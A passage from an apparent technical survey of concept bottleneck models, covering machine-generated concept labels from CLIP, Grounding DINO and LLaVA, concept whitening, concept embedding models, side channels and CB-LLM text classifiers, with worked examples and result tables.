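Finally, the program trains f on the species labels with the elastic net, using α = 0.99 and a penalty strong enough to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per species, so each species depends on about a seventh of the 211 concepts. A concept's contribution to an answer is its weight times its rescaled score. In one correctly classified photo of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributed most, and a low score for "a rosy breast" also helped. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.8 and a score of 3 for "a red head" would add 2.4, and a weight of −0.3 and a score of −1 for "a rosy breast" would add 0.3.

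No one checked which birds had red heads. GPT-3 supplied the phrase, CLIP ranked the photos, and W learned to reproduce the ranking. If CLIP gives a high score to any bird with a lot of red on it, W learns to do the same, and the unit is still named "a red head".

A sparse f makes some errors easy to repair. Only 34,550 of the about 4.5 million weights in the ImageNet model's last layer are nonzero. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for mistakes in which the concept scores seemed right and the weights seemed wrong. In one, the model classified a grasshopper as a cricket, so they changed the weights connecting the concept "a green color" to both classes. Five such edits changed ten weights in total, which corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong.

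### Choosing concepts and confirming them

LaBo, the method of Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, puts more effort into selecting concepts. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model splits them into short phrases. The program removes class names from the phrases, then picks a fixed number for each class. It looks for a set C that maximises

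α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts, and D(c) measures discriminability, or how strongly a concept points to a few classes. The program averages CLIP's scores for the concept over each class's training images, converts the averages into shares p that add up to 1, and computes D(c) = Σ p ln p. With three classes, a concept with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets −0.64, while one with equal shares gets −1.10, so the program is more likely to choose the first, more distinctive concept.

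The second sum measures coverage. For each candidate phrase s for the class, it adds the text similarity φ between s and the closest chosen concept. Once the set contains "red head", adding "crimson head" gains little, but adding "white belly" may gain a lot. Because of these diminishing returns, a program that repeatedly adds the best remaining concept is guaranteed to get within a constant factor of the best possible total.

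LaBo then uses CLIP's scores directly as concept scores, so it has no g to train. Its f starts with higher weights between each class and the concepts GPT-3 produced for that class, which helps when training images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63% task accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 52% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. A softmax function makes all of LaBo's weights positive, so no concept can count against a class as "a rosy breast" counted against the woodpecker.

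D(c) favors concepts whose CLIP scores separate the classes, even if those scores don't reflect what the concepts mean. To get firmer evidence that a concept is present, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a text description and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image, each with a confidence score. If the detector draws a box for "a red head" with a high enough score, the photo is labelled 1 for that concept, and otherwise 0. They discard concepts that never get a box, then train g on these labels with the cross-entropy loss. They also train on crops that contain a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

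However, the program queries the detector only about the concepts the language model listed for the image's own class. If "a red head" is on the woodpecker's list but not on another red-headed bird's list, every photo of the other bird gets a 0 for it. The labels therefore depend on the species as well as the photo, much like the class-level labels of Koh and colleagues.

The method also needs a cut-off for the detector's confidence. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) sets it with conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to keep an average loss below a chosen limit. The paper's three losses measure whether an image's concepts suit it better than other classes' concepts do, represent the class's full list, and avoid repetition. None of these losses compares a label with a human judgement of the image, so the guarantee does not limit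 the share of wrong labels.

### Naming what the network already represents

All of these methods begin with a list of words and hope that the network can detect what they describe. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, reverse the order. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors, using a large set of images without labels. The autoencoder turns each image vector a into a much longer list of strengths s, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions p:

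â = Σ s_j p_j

Training minimises ‖â − a‖² + λ Σ|s_j|. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many directions per image. To name a direction, the program compares it with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most common English words and picks the closest. The strengths then serve as concept scores for a sparse linear f. In one example, "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the answer "ball pit". The same bottleneck works for several datasets because nobody chose its concepts for a particular task.

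The word closest to a direction may still describe it poorly. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated each direction. People found these images more consistent than those for CLIP's original units, but less consistent when the direction matched its word less closely. Users also can't specify the concepts, so a radiologist who needs a score for "bone spur" gets one only if the autoencoder happens to find a direction for it.

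*Concepts from Representations* (2026) likewise first extracts concepts from a trained network's features. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, summarises and scores these candidate concepts, and an algorithm selects some of them for the bottleneck. The method then approximates each image's vector as a sparse combination of concept vectors, and a linear layer predicts the answer from this approximation.

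### Whether the machine-made labels are right

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared machine-made labels with human or otherwise known ones. They gave every method the dataset's own list of concepts, so that each machine label could be checked against a known value. CUB supplied 112 concepts. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, supplied 39, such as "eyeglasses", for predicting gender. Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes, supplied 42 for detecting a red pill-shaped object.

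They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. In the table, the first number is precision (the share of a model's "present" labels that are right) and the second is recall (the share of the present concepts it finds). Both are macro averages, which give rare and common cases equal weight.

| Labels from | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
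| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues used true labels to turn CLIP's scores into yes-or-no answers, which helped its results. All three models did badly on Shapes3D, even though its concepts are simple colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes are too unlike the images the models learned from.

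Grounding DINO's result on CUB is surprisingly good, given how often even human labels for individual photos disagree with the class-level ones. The rule for querying the detector may partly explain this. If Debole and colleagues kept that rule and used class-level labels, the detector had few chances to assign a photo a concept that its species lacks.

Debole and colleagues then trained complete models on the machine labels and measured concept quality by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it. On Shapes3D, the label-free model's F1 score for the answer was 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a standard bottleneck model trained on true labels, but its concept AUC was 0.31, against the standard model's 0.99. On CelebA, it predicted gender slightly better than the standard model (0.99 against 0.95), but its concept AUC was much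 worse (0.41 against 0.75). An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and they don't explain why so many values are lower. This makes the exact figures hard to interpret, so the precision and recall of the labels are firmer evidence.

Scores for individual concepts also encoded related concepts. In the CLIP-based Shapes3D models, the score for "green object" carried information about green floors, green walls and even lime-coloured ones.

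The concept lists, at least, were sound in this comparison, but a list written by a language model can include things no photo could show. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" in the label-free model's published bird concepts, even after filtering. LaBo's list included a phrase about being named after Grandma Moses. Srivastava and colleagues say their detector filters out non-visual concepts automatically, but their list still contained "a loud, melodious song" and "a trackpad or mouse".

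Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a CLIP-based bottleneck model on CUB using all 312 of the dataset's original attributes. It reached 75.8% task accuracy but only 24.4% concept accuracy. They don't define concept accuracy precisely, but it must be stricter than the share of attributes labelled correctly, because a model that always answered "absent" would score far above 24% on that measure.

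CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. In one of their examples, the eight highest-scoring concepts for a mostly red bird included a red eye and a red wing. After training on some human labels, the model ranked a black eye and a black wing near the top instead. Mistakes like CLIP's would turn the woodpecker's "a red head" into a score for redness in general.

Consistent mistakes of this sort can do more damage than random ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues analysed a concept layer with a single linear projection, trained on machine labels. Its weights are also the best ones for the true labels if the average of

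(machine label − true label) × feature

is zero for every feature of the network. Mistakes that have nothing to do with the features cancel out over many images. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the mistakes follow the water features, and the projection learns water under the name "boat".

They tested this on Elements with several sources of labels. The last column again uses a label predictor that applies the correct rule.

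| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained f | Task accuracy, correct f |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, a newer vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO often failed to find concepts that were present, which explains the apparent contradiction in its row. A model trained on its labels can get most concepts right by answering "absent" and still describe almost no object correctly. The correct f then does barely better than guessing among the 36 classes.

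Random errors are harmless only when there are enough examples to average them out. CUB has only about 6,000 training photos and many rare concepts, which may be why random flips did so much harm in Park and colleagues' tests on it.

A small number of human labels can make the concepts much more accurate. Selvaraj and colleagues added a trainable correction to CLIP's scores and supplied human concept labels for nine photos of each species. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, and task accuracy from 75.8% to 81.5%. *Concepts Worth Having* reports that concepts are more accurate than in purely machine-labelled models when people annotate as little as 1% of the data.

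Human labels matter most in specialised fields. On images of white blood cells, a version of CLIP made for pathology got 42.6% of the cell attributes right. With the correction and half of the human labels, accuracy rose to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of an ordinary network trained to predict the attributes. For medical datasets that have human labels, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that use them.

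## Concept whitening, concept embeddings and side channels

In a plain bottleneck, f receives one number per concept, so its answer depends only on those numbers. Three other designs also use named concepts in a layer but let more information through. Concept whitening ties some axes of an ordinary layer to named concepts and leaves the rest free. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector. Hybrid models place unnamed units beside the concept scores. All three designs aim to protect task accuracy, and in each the scores a user sees are only part of what the rest of the network receives.

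### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a layer that replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that gives each unit's activations a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Batch normalisation does not remove correlations between units. If two units tend to rise and fall together, images of different things can produce activations that point in similar directions, so a direction is a poor marker of a concept. Concept whitening removes the correlations, then rotates the activations so that each chosen axis responds to one concept.

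Let z be the d activations for one image, μ their mean over many images and Σ their covariance matrix. The whitening step computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Many matrices W satisfy this condition. Chen and colleagues use W = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the eigenvectors of Σ and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the corresponding eigenvalues. After whitening, every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated.

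Take a layer with only two units, each with variance 1, and a covariance of 0.8 between them. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix,

Σ = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

W = [1.491, −0.745; −0.745, 1.491]

The activations vary most when both units move together (variance 1.8) and least when they move in opposite directions (variance 0.2). W shrinks the first kind of variation by a factor of 1.34 and stretches the second by 2.24, so both end up with variance 1.

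Suppose photos of beds average (1, 0.2) on the two units, measured from the overall mean, and photos of airplanes average (0.6, 1). These averages point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.67. Whitening moves them to (1.34, −0.45) and (0.15, 1.04), and their cosine similarity falls to −0.18.

Whitened activations stay white however one rotates them, so the developer can pick the rotation that suits the concepts. Let m_j be the average whitened activation over example images of concept j, and let the columns q_1 to q_d of a matrix Q be the new axes. Training looks for the Q that

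maximises Σ q_jᵀ m_j, subject to QᵀQ = I

The sum runs over the k named concepts. The constraint keeps the axes at right angles to each other and at length 1. Without it, training could raise the sum just by making the axes longer.

In the example, the best rotation turns both axes clockwise by 14 degrees. Bed photos then average 1.41 on the "bed" axis and −0.11 on the "airplane" axis. Airplane photos average 1.05 on the "airplane" axis and −0.11 on the "bed" axis.

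Training alternates between the task and the concepts. While the network learns from batches of task images, Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, a batch of example images for each concept updates Q and nothing else. The update is

Q_new = (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Q and η is the step size. An ordinary gradient step would push the axes slightly away from right angles each time. This formula, the Cayley transform, keeps them exactly at right angles. In two dimensions, it just turns both axes by the same angle.

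The example images can come from another dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the task images. But because these images update only Q, they don't train the earlier layers to detect the concepts. If a layer's features don't distinguish sclerosis from healthy bone, no rotation will produce a sclerosis axis. In a jointly trained bottleneck, by contrast, the concept loss updates g.

Chen and colleagues took four networks trained to recognise scenes in the Places365 dataset, replaced one normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening layer, and trained for one more pass through the data. Each run aligned three concepts chosen from 80 kinds of object. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. Changes this small aren't surprising, since whitening and rotation are reversible and so the layer discards no information.

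The purity of an axis was measured by its AUC for the named concept. In the 16th layer of an 18-layer network, the AUC was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". In the second layer, it was 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, and the images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. An early layer can't represent an airplane, so the axis captures the closest feature that the layer does represent. The named axes were generally purer than concept activation vectors or the best single unit in an ordinary network.

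Whitening also separated the concepts. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with concept whitening. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts, the similarity was still about 0.74. Training units to predict concepts therefore doesn't by itself separate the concepts in the rest of the layer.

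### The axes without names

Concept whitening isn't a bottleneck, because the later layers receive every axis and can rely on the unnamed ones. Chen and colleagues trained a network to detect malignant skin lesions and named two of the 512 axes in one layer, one for patients under 20 and one for lesions at least 10 mm across. To measure an axis's importance, they shuffled its values among the images and checked how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, but the size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the others.

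The most important axis was the 76th, which had no name. Its highest-scoring images suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors use in diagnosis, but the dataset had no border labels to check this against. A doctor who looked only at the two named axes would have missed it. The discovery is useful to a developer looking for concepts to add, but it doesn't explain why the network called a particular lesion malignant.

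Even the named axes carry information about other concepts. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a whitened network to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left the rest free to represent "is a 3". The axes passed all of Chen and colleagues' purity checks, yet Mahinpei and colleagues could predict any of the three concepts from any axis.

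They give two reasons. First, the purity checks reduce each axis to one number per image, but the later layers receive a map of values, one for each location in the image. Second, uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x².

Barton, Le and colleagues, in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, try to give the unnamed axes at least a rough meaning. They divide the axes into groups such as "nape colour", each with some labelled axes and at least one free axis. When an image has only the general label, alignment increases the response of whichever axis in the group already responds to it most. In one test, they labelled black, green, red and white napes and added photos of blue napes without a specific label. The free axis came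 to respond to blue napes. The green axis worked less well, and several of its highest-scoring photos showed green leaves behind the bird.

With 36 specific bird concepts, Barton and colleagues report an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the original method and 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model. In another analysis in the same paper, they report a purity of only 0.62 for what appears to be the same network and nearly the same measure, and 0.87 when an axis has to distinguish only concepts within its own group. They don't explain the difference, so the advantage over a bottleneck model is uncertain. The drop in task accuracy was mostly below 2% and always below 5%.

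An earlier extension, *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), adds a constraint that preserves parent-child relations among 21 concepts, but it has no free axes. Other papers use the method outside photography. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies whitening and rotation to a network that classifies crystals, and *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) uses the whitening step to try to steer a model towards safer answers.

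### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, keep the list of concepts but give each one more room. From the image, the network computes two vectors of m numbers for each concept i. One, c_i⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c_i⁻, represents it as absent. A small scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, reads both vectors and produces the probability p_i that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors:

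ĉ_i = p_i c_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) c_i⁻

The label predictor f, a single linear layer, receives all k mixed vectors, or k × m numbers. The user sees only the k probabilities. The concept and label predictors are trained jointly, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities.

Suppose m = 2 and the model gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.9 for some x-ray, with c⁺ = (2, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−1, 0.3). The mixed vector is

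0.9 × (2, 0.5) + 0.1 × (−1, 0.3) = (1.7, 0.48)

A radiologist who sees no spur sets p to 0, and f receives (−1, 0.3) instead. A second x-ray might also get 0.9, but with c⁺ = (1.1, 2) and c⁻ = (−0.4, 1.5), which gives a mixed vector of (0.95, 1.95). The radiologist sees the same score for both x-rays, but f receives quite different numbers. Correcting both scores to 0 would still give f different numbers, because c⁻ also comes from the image.

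If training used only predicted probabilities, f would rarely receive the unmixed vectors that a correction produces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore simulate corrections during training, a technique they call RandInt. Each p_i in each training example has a 0.25 probability of being replaced by the true label, which means about 28 replacements per photo with 112 concepts. After a replacement, the mixed vector is exactly c⁺ if the concept is present and c⁻ if it is absent, so the task loss updates only the vector that matches the true label.

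RandInt slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected, but it made later corrections much more effective. Raising the intervention probability above 0.25 added little further benefit. RandInt particularly suits concept embedding models because the task loss can still adjust a concept's vector after the true label replaces its predicted score. A plain bottleneck has no such vector, and RandInt reduced the benefit of corrections there when the concept set was incomplete.

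### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared their design with plain bottlenecks and with hybrid models that had the same total number of units. All the models used a linear f. The table gives task accuracy in per cent.

| Model | XOR | Dot | Birds (CUB) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 99.3 | 97.6 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| Plain, hard scores | 51.3 | 48.0 | 67.1 | 24.2 |
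| Plain, soft scores | 51.4 | 48.2 | 73.0 | 25.1 |
| Hybrid | 99.2 | 96.7 | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 99.2 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 30.6 |

The face task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight attributes, but the models get labels for only six of them. Knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. On this task, the embedding and hybrid models beat the plain ones by about five points or more. The hybrid model's result on birds varied a lot between training runs, so the gap between it and the embedding model there may be partly due to chance.

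The two synthetic tasks show most clearly where the gains come from. In XOR, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but a weighted sum of two yes-or-no values can't compute it, so the plain models do no better than guessing. The embedding model's f is also linear and adds up a separate contribution from each concept's vector, so it can get XOR right only if the vector for one concept also carries information about the other.

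In Dot, each example has two random arrows in a plane. The two concepts record whether each arrow points within 90 degrees of a fixed reference arrow, and the task is to predict whether the two arrows point within 90 degrees of each other. A rule that uses only the true concept values can be right at most 75% of the time. The embedding model was right 97% of the time, so it must have used information about the arrows that the concepts don't express.

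Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information still flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise every vector. That seems too strong. The labels constrain only p_i, a single number computed from the 2m numbers in the two vectors, so the vectors can still differ in many other ways. In their examples from the bird model, photos with similar vectors for "white wings" tended to show the same species.

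This freedom makes the design useful when concepts are few. With only 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, the embedding model still had 76.8% task accuracy and 95.5% concept accuracy, whereas the plain models lost much more accuracy. The hybrid model had similar task accuracy, at 77.2%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the 84 omitted concepts. The probes were right 94.3% of the time on the embeddings and 91.8% on the hybrid layer. They take this as evidence that the embeddings are more interpretable, but it also means vectors named after 28 concepts carry a good deal of information about 84 others. CUB's labels are class-level, so a probe could predict the omitted concepts from any layer that encodes the species.

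### Unnamed units beside the concepts

A hybrid model adds unnamed units to the layer of concept scores and passes both to f. In the notation Espinosa Zarlenga uses for the whole family, the output is f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ holds the concept representations and ψ(x) can be any function of the input. ψ(x) is a side channel, as is the residual that Yuksekgonul and colleagues add to their post-hoc models.

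*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a less obvious kind of side channel. One model learns a set of logic rules, and its side channel selects the rule to apply to each image's concepts. The user can read the selected rule but can't see why it was selected.

Designers add side channels mainly because concept sets are incomplete. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut CUB to 22 concepts and the animal dataset AwA2 to nine. Their design has 20 unnamed units. The table shows task accuracy in per cent, and every model in it has a linear f.

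| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck, hard scores | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Standard network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |

For the animals, a linear classifier given the true concept values can reach only 76.2% accuracy, so the unnamed units must supply information missing from the concept list. For the birds, the true values of the 22 concepts would be enough for 84.9%, but the plain model gets only 47.9%, largely because it predicts some concepts wrongly. The side channel therefore lets the model compensate for wrong concept predictions as well as gaps in the list.

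A side channel can also make up for a simple f. Debot and Marra point out that a linear f can't learn XOR from the two concepts alone, so the model will use the side channel to get the answer, even though the concepts contain all the information it needs. A developer who chooses a linear f because its weights are easy to read may therefore get a model that relies more on its unnamed units.

Removing the side channel can lower a model's performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, concepts discovered in training, and a residual. The developers kept the residual. Without it, concepts account for 100% of the state by construction, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

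### What a user can no longer read

In the earlier toy x-ray model, the three concept scores gave a total of 1.0, and setting "bone spur" to 0 lowered it to −1.7 and changed the answer to "not severe". An unnamed unit with a value of 1.2 and a weight of 2 would add 2.4 points, raising the original total to 3.4. Setting "bone spur" to 0 would then lower the total only to 0.7, so the answer would stay "severe". The radiologist could see that the unnamed unit contributed 2.4 points, but not whether it represented cartilage loss, the patient's age or the same spur she had just ruled out.

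Debot and Marra distinguish being able to read the function f from being able to read its inputs. In their extreme example, a single side-channel unit encodes the answer and a linear f copies it, so the weights are easy to read but don't explain the prediction. Accurate concept scores would in that case be no more informative than those of a multi-task model, which predicts concepts on a separate branch.

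Researchers can't safely assume that a spare unit will learn a missing concept that they can then name. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to tell whether at least two were. The model had labels for two of the concepts and a spare unit for the third. Across training runs, the spare unit's AUC for the third concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4. Some runs may have learned the concept with its sign reversed, which gives an AUC near 0. The unit also sometimes held information about the two labeled concepts.

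The next table compares the designs. The bird figures are for 112 concepts and the 16-number vectors that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used.

| Design | What the label predictor receives | What a user sees | What a correction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 112 scores | The same 112 scores | The score |
| Concept whitening | Every axis, such as 512 with two named | Activations on the named axes | No established procedure |
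| Concept embeddings | 112 vectors, or 1,792 numbers | 112 probabilities | Which of the concept's two vectors f receives |
| Hybrid of equal size | 112 scores and 1,680 unnamed units | 112 scores | The score, usually not the unnamed units |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left concept whitening out of their comparison because it offers no clear way to intervene. The embedding and hybrid models pass on the same number of values, and their task accuracy is often similar. Only the embedding model assigns every value to a concept, so correcting a concept means replacing 16 values rather than one.

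### Keeping the side channel in check

A developer can limit how much a model relies on a side channel by switching the channel off at random during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this with the whole channel, which forces the model to predict as much as it can from the concepts. In its experiments, the channel then mainly helped with classes that the concepts couldn't distinguish. Users can also switch the channel off in the finished model to get an answer based on the concepts alone.

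Debot and Marra measure this by computing each answer twice, once normally and once with the side channel's value for that image replaced by its distribution over the whole training set. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the two answers agree. With 1,000 images, the inequality they use gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way at 95% confidence, not the two they state. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Penalizing the difference between the two predictions during training makes the model rely more on its concepts.

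Marcou and colleagues instead make the unnamed units respond to corrections. For each image, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the logits of the concepts and the unnamed units. When a user corrects a concept, the standard formula for conditional distributions updates the rest. With one concept c and one unnamed unit r, the mean of r changes by

(covariance of r and c / variance of c) × (corrected logit − predicted logit)

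If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and a correction raises the "bone spur" logit from −1 to 3, the unnamed unit's mean rises by 2. If the unit carried evidence about the spur, its value is now consistent with the radiologist's correction. Marcou and colleagues also add a loss that penalizes wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. Without that loss, a version with 500 unnamed units barely responded to corrections.

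The update works only if the model learns a sizeable covariance for the individual image. A concept and an unnamed unit can rise and fall together across images just because the network predicts high means for both on the same images. The covariance within each image can then be close to zero, so correcting the concept barely changes the unnamed unit.

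## Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model that writes text can hardly do without a side channel, although an image classifier with a good concept list can. A bird classifier picks one of 200 species, while a language model picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Choosing among 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits, about twice as many as choosing among 200 species. Sixteen yes-or-no concepts could supply that much information only if every token had its own combination of them, and no sixteen properties with ordinary names come close to achieving that. The next token depends on topic, grammar, spelling, tone and names mentioned several paragraphs earlier.

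Tokens are also hard to assign to concepts. *Conceptizer* (2026) adds a concept loss to next-token training, and its concepts are groups of related words, such as one containing "carefree", "casual" and "offhand". In Llama and Qwen2.5, the token "care" belongs to 45 concepts, 12 of them only because longer words like "careening" and "carefree" begin with that token. Falcon3 has a single token for "carefree", so "care" belongs to a different set of concepts in that model.

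Text classification avoids most of these problems, because the answer is still one of a few classes.

### Classifying text

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built CB-LLM, a text classifier designed much like the label-free image models. They tested it on datasets of film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news stories (AG News) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), with two to 14 classes each.

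ChatGPT first lists concepts for each class. The prompt for negative Yelp reviews contains four examples, including "Overpriced" and "Unprofessional service", and an instruction to list 100 more. The full lists contain 248 concepts for Yelp and 476 for DBpedia. A sentence embedding model then turns each concept and each training text into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the text's score for that concept. As with CLIP, a high score means only that the phrase suits the text.

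The next step, automatic concept correction, sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from another class's list. Suppose a review labeled "negative" praises the lobster but complains about the price, and scores 0.6 for "Overpriced", 0.5 for "Amazing flavors" and −0.1 for "Unprofessional service". The correction keeps the 0.6 and sets the other two scores to 0. The zero is reasonable for "Unprofessional service", since the review doesn't mention the service. But the review praises the food, so the correction has replaced a good label for "Amazing flavors" with a wrong one.

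Training then adjusts a language model and a concept layer on top of it to reproduce the corrected scores. The layer sets its negative outputs to zero, because a negative score for "Overpriced" could mean either that the food was cheap or that the review didn't discuss the price. Finally, a sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. The table shows task accuracy in per cent when training starts from RoBERTa, a fairly small language model.

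| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Bottleneck with labels from Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| RoBERTa without a bottleneck | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With correction, CB-LLM stays within 0.6 points of the unrestricted model and slightly outperforms it on two datasets. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they started from GPT-2 or the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

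The correction adds 3.6 points on average by using the correct class label. It leaves nonzero targets only for concepts from the correct class, so the targets reveal the class even when they are wrong about the concepts. A layer trained on them can learn to detect "negative review" in each of its hundred or so negative units. The class-level bird labels have the same weakness, and in both cases task accuracy is poor evidence that the model relies on the concepts its units are named after.

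The row with labels from Llama 3 represents two earlier methods, in which a large language model judges every concept in every text. For DBpedia, that would take about 267 million queries. Sun and colleagues therefore used Llama 3 8B to label only 1,000 texts per dataset, which took up to 8.8 hours. Their own method scored all 560,000 DBpedia texts in 1.7 hours. It is clearly faster, but the accuracy comparison is between models trained on very different amounts of data.

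Human raters mostly preferred CB-LLM as well. Mechanical Turk workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matched the texts that most activated its unit. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the model with Llama 3 labels averaged 2.75, though both scored 3.47 on film reviews. When workers compared the two models' explanations for the same text, half of the judgements favoured CB-LLM.

One of the film units suggests that a unit can respond to sentences that match the topic of its name but not the opinion. The unit is named "Clever and unexpected humor", but one of the five sentences that activated it most describes humour based on elbows in the face and spit in the eye, which is probably a criticism.

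Sun and colleagues also tested the "Overpriced" unit by switching it off, which changed the Yelp model's answer from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. According to a separate model that classifies whether a text implies a statement, 2,162 of these reviews (79%) called something overpriced. So the unit responds mainly to complaints about price. The other 564 reviews may contain price complaints that the separate model missed, or the unit may also respond to something else.

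*Concept Layers* (2025) points out that CB-LLM is still specific to one task, so each new task needs its own concept list and training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for news stories with pictures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed the concepts, and each concept's score was the sum of its similarities to the article's abstract and to the photo. A jointly trained model reached 98.1% task accuracy, against 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. However, the concepts it predicted worst also carried the most extra information about the answer. To address this, Moreau and colleagues penalised that information during training and gave f a learned curve for each concept instead of a single weight.

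### Generating text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues start from Llama 3 8B and pass its final hidden state through two parallel layers, one with named units and one without. A linear layer then maps both outputs to a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The concepts are the datasets' class labels, so the AG News model has four named units, for world, sport, business and technology news. The unnamed layer has to supply everything else needed to write a sentence.

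If the unnamed layer also represents the topic, the model can ignore its "sport" unit, and changing that unit will do little. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to prevent this. A linear classifier learns to predict the topic from the unnamed layer, while the unnamed layer learns to keep the classifier undecided by minimising

Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to topic j. If the classifier gives 0.97 to sport and 0.01 to each of the other three topics, the sum is −0.17. If it gives 0.25 to all four, the sum is −1.39, the lowest possible value. The finished model doesn't include the classifier.

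To test steering, Sun and colleagues set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, and had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier then checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which reflects how poorly another language model, here the original Llama 3 8B, predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

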